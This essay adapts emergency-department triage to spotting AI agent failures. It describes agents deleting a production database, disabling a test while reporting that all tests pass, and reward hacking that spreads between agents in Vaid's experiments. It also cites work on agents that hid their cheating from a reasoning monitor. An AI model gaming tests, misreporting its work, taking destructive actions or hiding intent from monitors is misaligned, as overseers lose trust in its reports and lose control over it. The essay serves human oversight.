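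Overrides of this kind seem to make low-urgency ratings safer. Physician's Weekly summarises a study of 229,744 patients at a hospital that uses software to apply the Canadian scale. Nurses changed the software's level for 8.5% of patients, mostly upward. Among the visits they changed, those the nurses rated 4 or 5 led to fewer deaths, intensive care consultations and admissions than those the software had rated 4 or 5.

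A company can't ban downward overrides outright, because rules can rate cases as more urgent than they are. In *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care*, nurses overruled the scale for 1,714 of 16,735 children. Of the 735 overruled cases rated very urgent on the scale, the nurses lowered 720. Including the decreases reported for two less urgent categories, they lowered at least 815 cases, or about 5% of all the children. A company with a similar rate would need a second reviewer for about one case in 20, which is manageable once software has removed most of the cases.

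If two reviewers would each wrongly lower one serious case in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly lower the same case only one time in 100. Independence is hard to achieve because people with the same training may make the same mistake, as the Swiss nurses did. The second reviewer should at least read the log before reading the first reviewer's reason. That reason should name the fact that makes the case safe, so that someone can check it.

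One risk is that nobody will ever lower a level. The dispatchers interviewed for *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* treat their protocol as mandatory, and many follow it exactly even when they judge that no ambulance is needed. They do this partly to protect themselves against complaints, and several say that it obviously increases overtriage. Engineers will behave the same way if a company punishes those whose documented decisions turn out badly. Aviation has a useful precedent. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* notes that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses.

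If engineers keep lowering the urgency of cases raised by the same danger sign, the company should change the sign. In the Manchester study, signs involving fever accounted for 27% of the overruled cases.

### Repeat triage and grouping

*Evaluation of Nurse‐Led Triage in the Emergency Department*, which covers 493,211 Spanish triage episodes, found that staff re-evaluated high-acuity patients more often. That makes sense for patients known to be ill, but it does little for those a nurse wrongly placed at a low level. Step 5 therefore applies to every case, including closed ones. Software can bring a closed case back after a day and again after a week, with any new log entries. People need to reread only the cases where something has changed.

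Repeat triage also has to establish whether a repair worked. Microsoft recommends monitoring an AI system for longer after a fix than ordinary software, because the same prompt can produce different output on different days. If a fault appears in one run in 50, a single clean run after the repair is almost no evidence that the repair worked, because an agent that still had the fault would also run cleanly 98% of the time. It would complete 150 runs without a failure only about 5% of the time (0.98¹⁵⁰). The monitoring period should therefore be set in runs as well as days.

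The same arithmetic applies to PagerDuty's plan to recheck alerts automatically before calling anyone. Scoring the same log again is sensible because it tests whether the first score was noise. But rerunning the agent and closing the case if the failure doesn't recur would discard most failures that happen only occasionally.

Step 6 groups cases that may have the same cause, as European banks must do with recurring outages. In Boston and colleagues' test, a monitor detected that the system was treating every document as an invoice, and produced 10,057 findings. The rules classed each finding as marginal, so none went to a person. Grouping would have combined them into a single case that appeared in every run, and no engineer would have called that marginal. It would also have reduced the 220 false findings about hidden files to one.

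Software can propose groups of cases that share recorded facts, such as the model version, tool or instructions. A person can then decide whether the cases belong together. The software should not have to decide which step caused a failure, since even people who read long logs closely often disagree about that.

### What an audit of closed cases can establish

Of the 10,000 runs, software with the ESI's accuracy would leave about 8,160 unflagged, two of them serious. At step 7, reviewers read a random sample of closed cases in full. Suppose they read 300 and find nothing serious. If the true rate of serious cases is p, the chance of that result is

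(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the true rate were about 1%, the chance of the audit finding nothing would be 5%. The audit therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower rates. For any audit that finds nothing, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases read.

One percent of 8,160 is about 80 serious failures.

| Serious failures among the closed cases | Chance that an audit of 300 finds none |
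|---|---|
| 2 | 93% |
| 20 | 47% |
| 80 | 5% |

An audit of this size can show that a triage system has broken down, but it can't distinguish a good system from a mediocre one. To lower the limit to 0.02%, reviewers would have to read about 15,000 cases, which is more than the company closed. They could read 300 a week for 50 weeks, but the result would describe a single system only if the agents and the rules stayed the same all year. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious failure they read. If they recognise four in five, the limit for 300 cases rises from 1% to 1.25%.

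Planting known failures takes less work, but it measures only how often the procedure misses failures of that kind. If a company plants 30 and its procedure escalates all of them, the miss rate for such failures is probably below 10%. OpenAI made a related check by comparing its monitor with reports from employees, and found that the monitor had flagged every interaction they reported. That is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, and the monitor may miss the same failures they do.

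### The three failures, one at a time

The deleted database needs only step 1, because deletion on a production system is on the list. Software suspends the agent's access and calls an engineer before anyone considers how serious the loss is. At step 6, the software looks for other agents that had the same access and the same kind of task.

Step 2 applies to the disabled test. Switching off a test is a danger sign, and so is a report that all tests pass when one did not run. Software reruns the test, which fails. The reviewer at step 3 learns from the form that the test checks whether the program charges customers the right amount. Overcharged customers might never recover some of the money, so the answer is "cannot tell" at best, and the case is escalated. If the test had checked the colour of a button, the reviewer would answer no, and a second reviewer would have to agree before the case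 could close.

The odd instruction, to keep a copy of some notes out of the weekly cleanup, is much harder. Nothing on the list covers it. It would match a danger sign only if someone had included requests to keep data out of a scheduled deletion. Otherwise the software closes the case, and a random audit of 300 of the 8,160 cases has less than a 4% chance of picking it.

If an engineer happens to see the message and feels uneasy, step 4 lets them raise it without further argument. The reviewer can't tell whether the instruction could lead to lasting harm, so the case stays open while software searches for similar messages from the same agent. For this type of failure, the procedure therefore depends on how well the company imagined possible dangers when it wrote the danger signs, and on the chance that a curious person reads the message.

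### Where agents differ from patients

Agents can learn to hide signs of a problem. Patients sometimes leave out embarrassing facts, but they rarely pretend to be well so that a nurse will send them away. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites research by Baker and colleagues on a monitor that read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, agents under strong training pressure kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid their intention. An agent's own account may therefore raise the level of a case but should never lower it, and danger signs should come from records the agent cannot edit.

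Patients also fall ill mostly independently, whereas a thousand copies of one agent share every weakness. In the calculation with 10,000 runs, the software caught an average of eight failures out of ten. If the ten failures are unrelated, the chance of missing all of them is 0.185¹⁰, or about one in 20 million. If all ten come from one fault and look the same in the logs, the software will catch all or none, and the chance of missing all ten is 18.5%. The average is the same in both cases, but a company can tolerate the first risk more easily.

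The largest difference is what happens after a mistake. Clinicians see patients again after triage, and Wandl and colleagues add that a simple test such as an electrocardiogram can soon move a patient to a lower level. A case closed by an agent is not examined again unless steps 5 and 7 provide for it, and there is usually no patient or relative to complain. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* points out that developers are often the only people who can see a hazard before it does harm, and have the least incentive to report it.

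A company has some advantages over a hospital in triage. An engineer can stop an agent, give it the same task again and read the logs of what it did, none of which a nurse can do with a patient. This is a reason to expect better triage of agents eventually, but only for failures that the logs record.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Infections don't spread through the notes that staff keep about patients, but cheating by AI agents might spread through the records they share. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to write code to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

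Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams and could read each other's submissions, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The cheating also started without an example. In teams whose shared record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence.

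Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read it cheated. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, as Vaid argues, but the copying of rejected cheats suggests that the record also shows them a working method. Removing the rejected code might therefore reduce copying more than labelling it would, though Vaid did not test this.

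The timing of warnings mattered a lot. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already accepted it. The same kind of warning made almost no difference when it was written as a note in the record. In another experiment, where agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

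Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents gave warnings, 12% of agents cheated in that later round.

These results may not carry over to other work. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

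The evidence on whether the cheating habit lasts is mixed. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

Something similar has happened outside experiments. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour spreading through a swarm of agents via a message board, and finds no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop it. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the board itself contributed. Either way, a company can't count on honest agents to report problems.

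One agent's cheat may be the first of many, so missing it risks more harm than the damage in its own run. Software should keep an agent's work out of shared records until the work passes tests the agent cannot see. Vaid similarly recommends that a system accept work only after hidden tests. When reviewers confirm a cheat, they should trace which agents read it, treat those agents' runs as one group at step 6, and restart the agents without the old conversation. Repeat triage has to keep pace with the agents, since a cheat may go through dozens of rounds of copying before a daily check.

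Suppose the agent's change disabling the test went into a code repository that 40 other agents read before an engineer rejected it. At the rate Vaid found after an AI reviewer's rejection, about 14 of them would also cheat. Even if the engineer judged the original case perfectly, they would still have 40 more runs to check.
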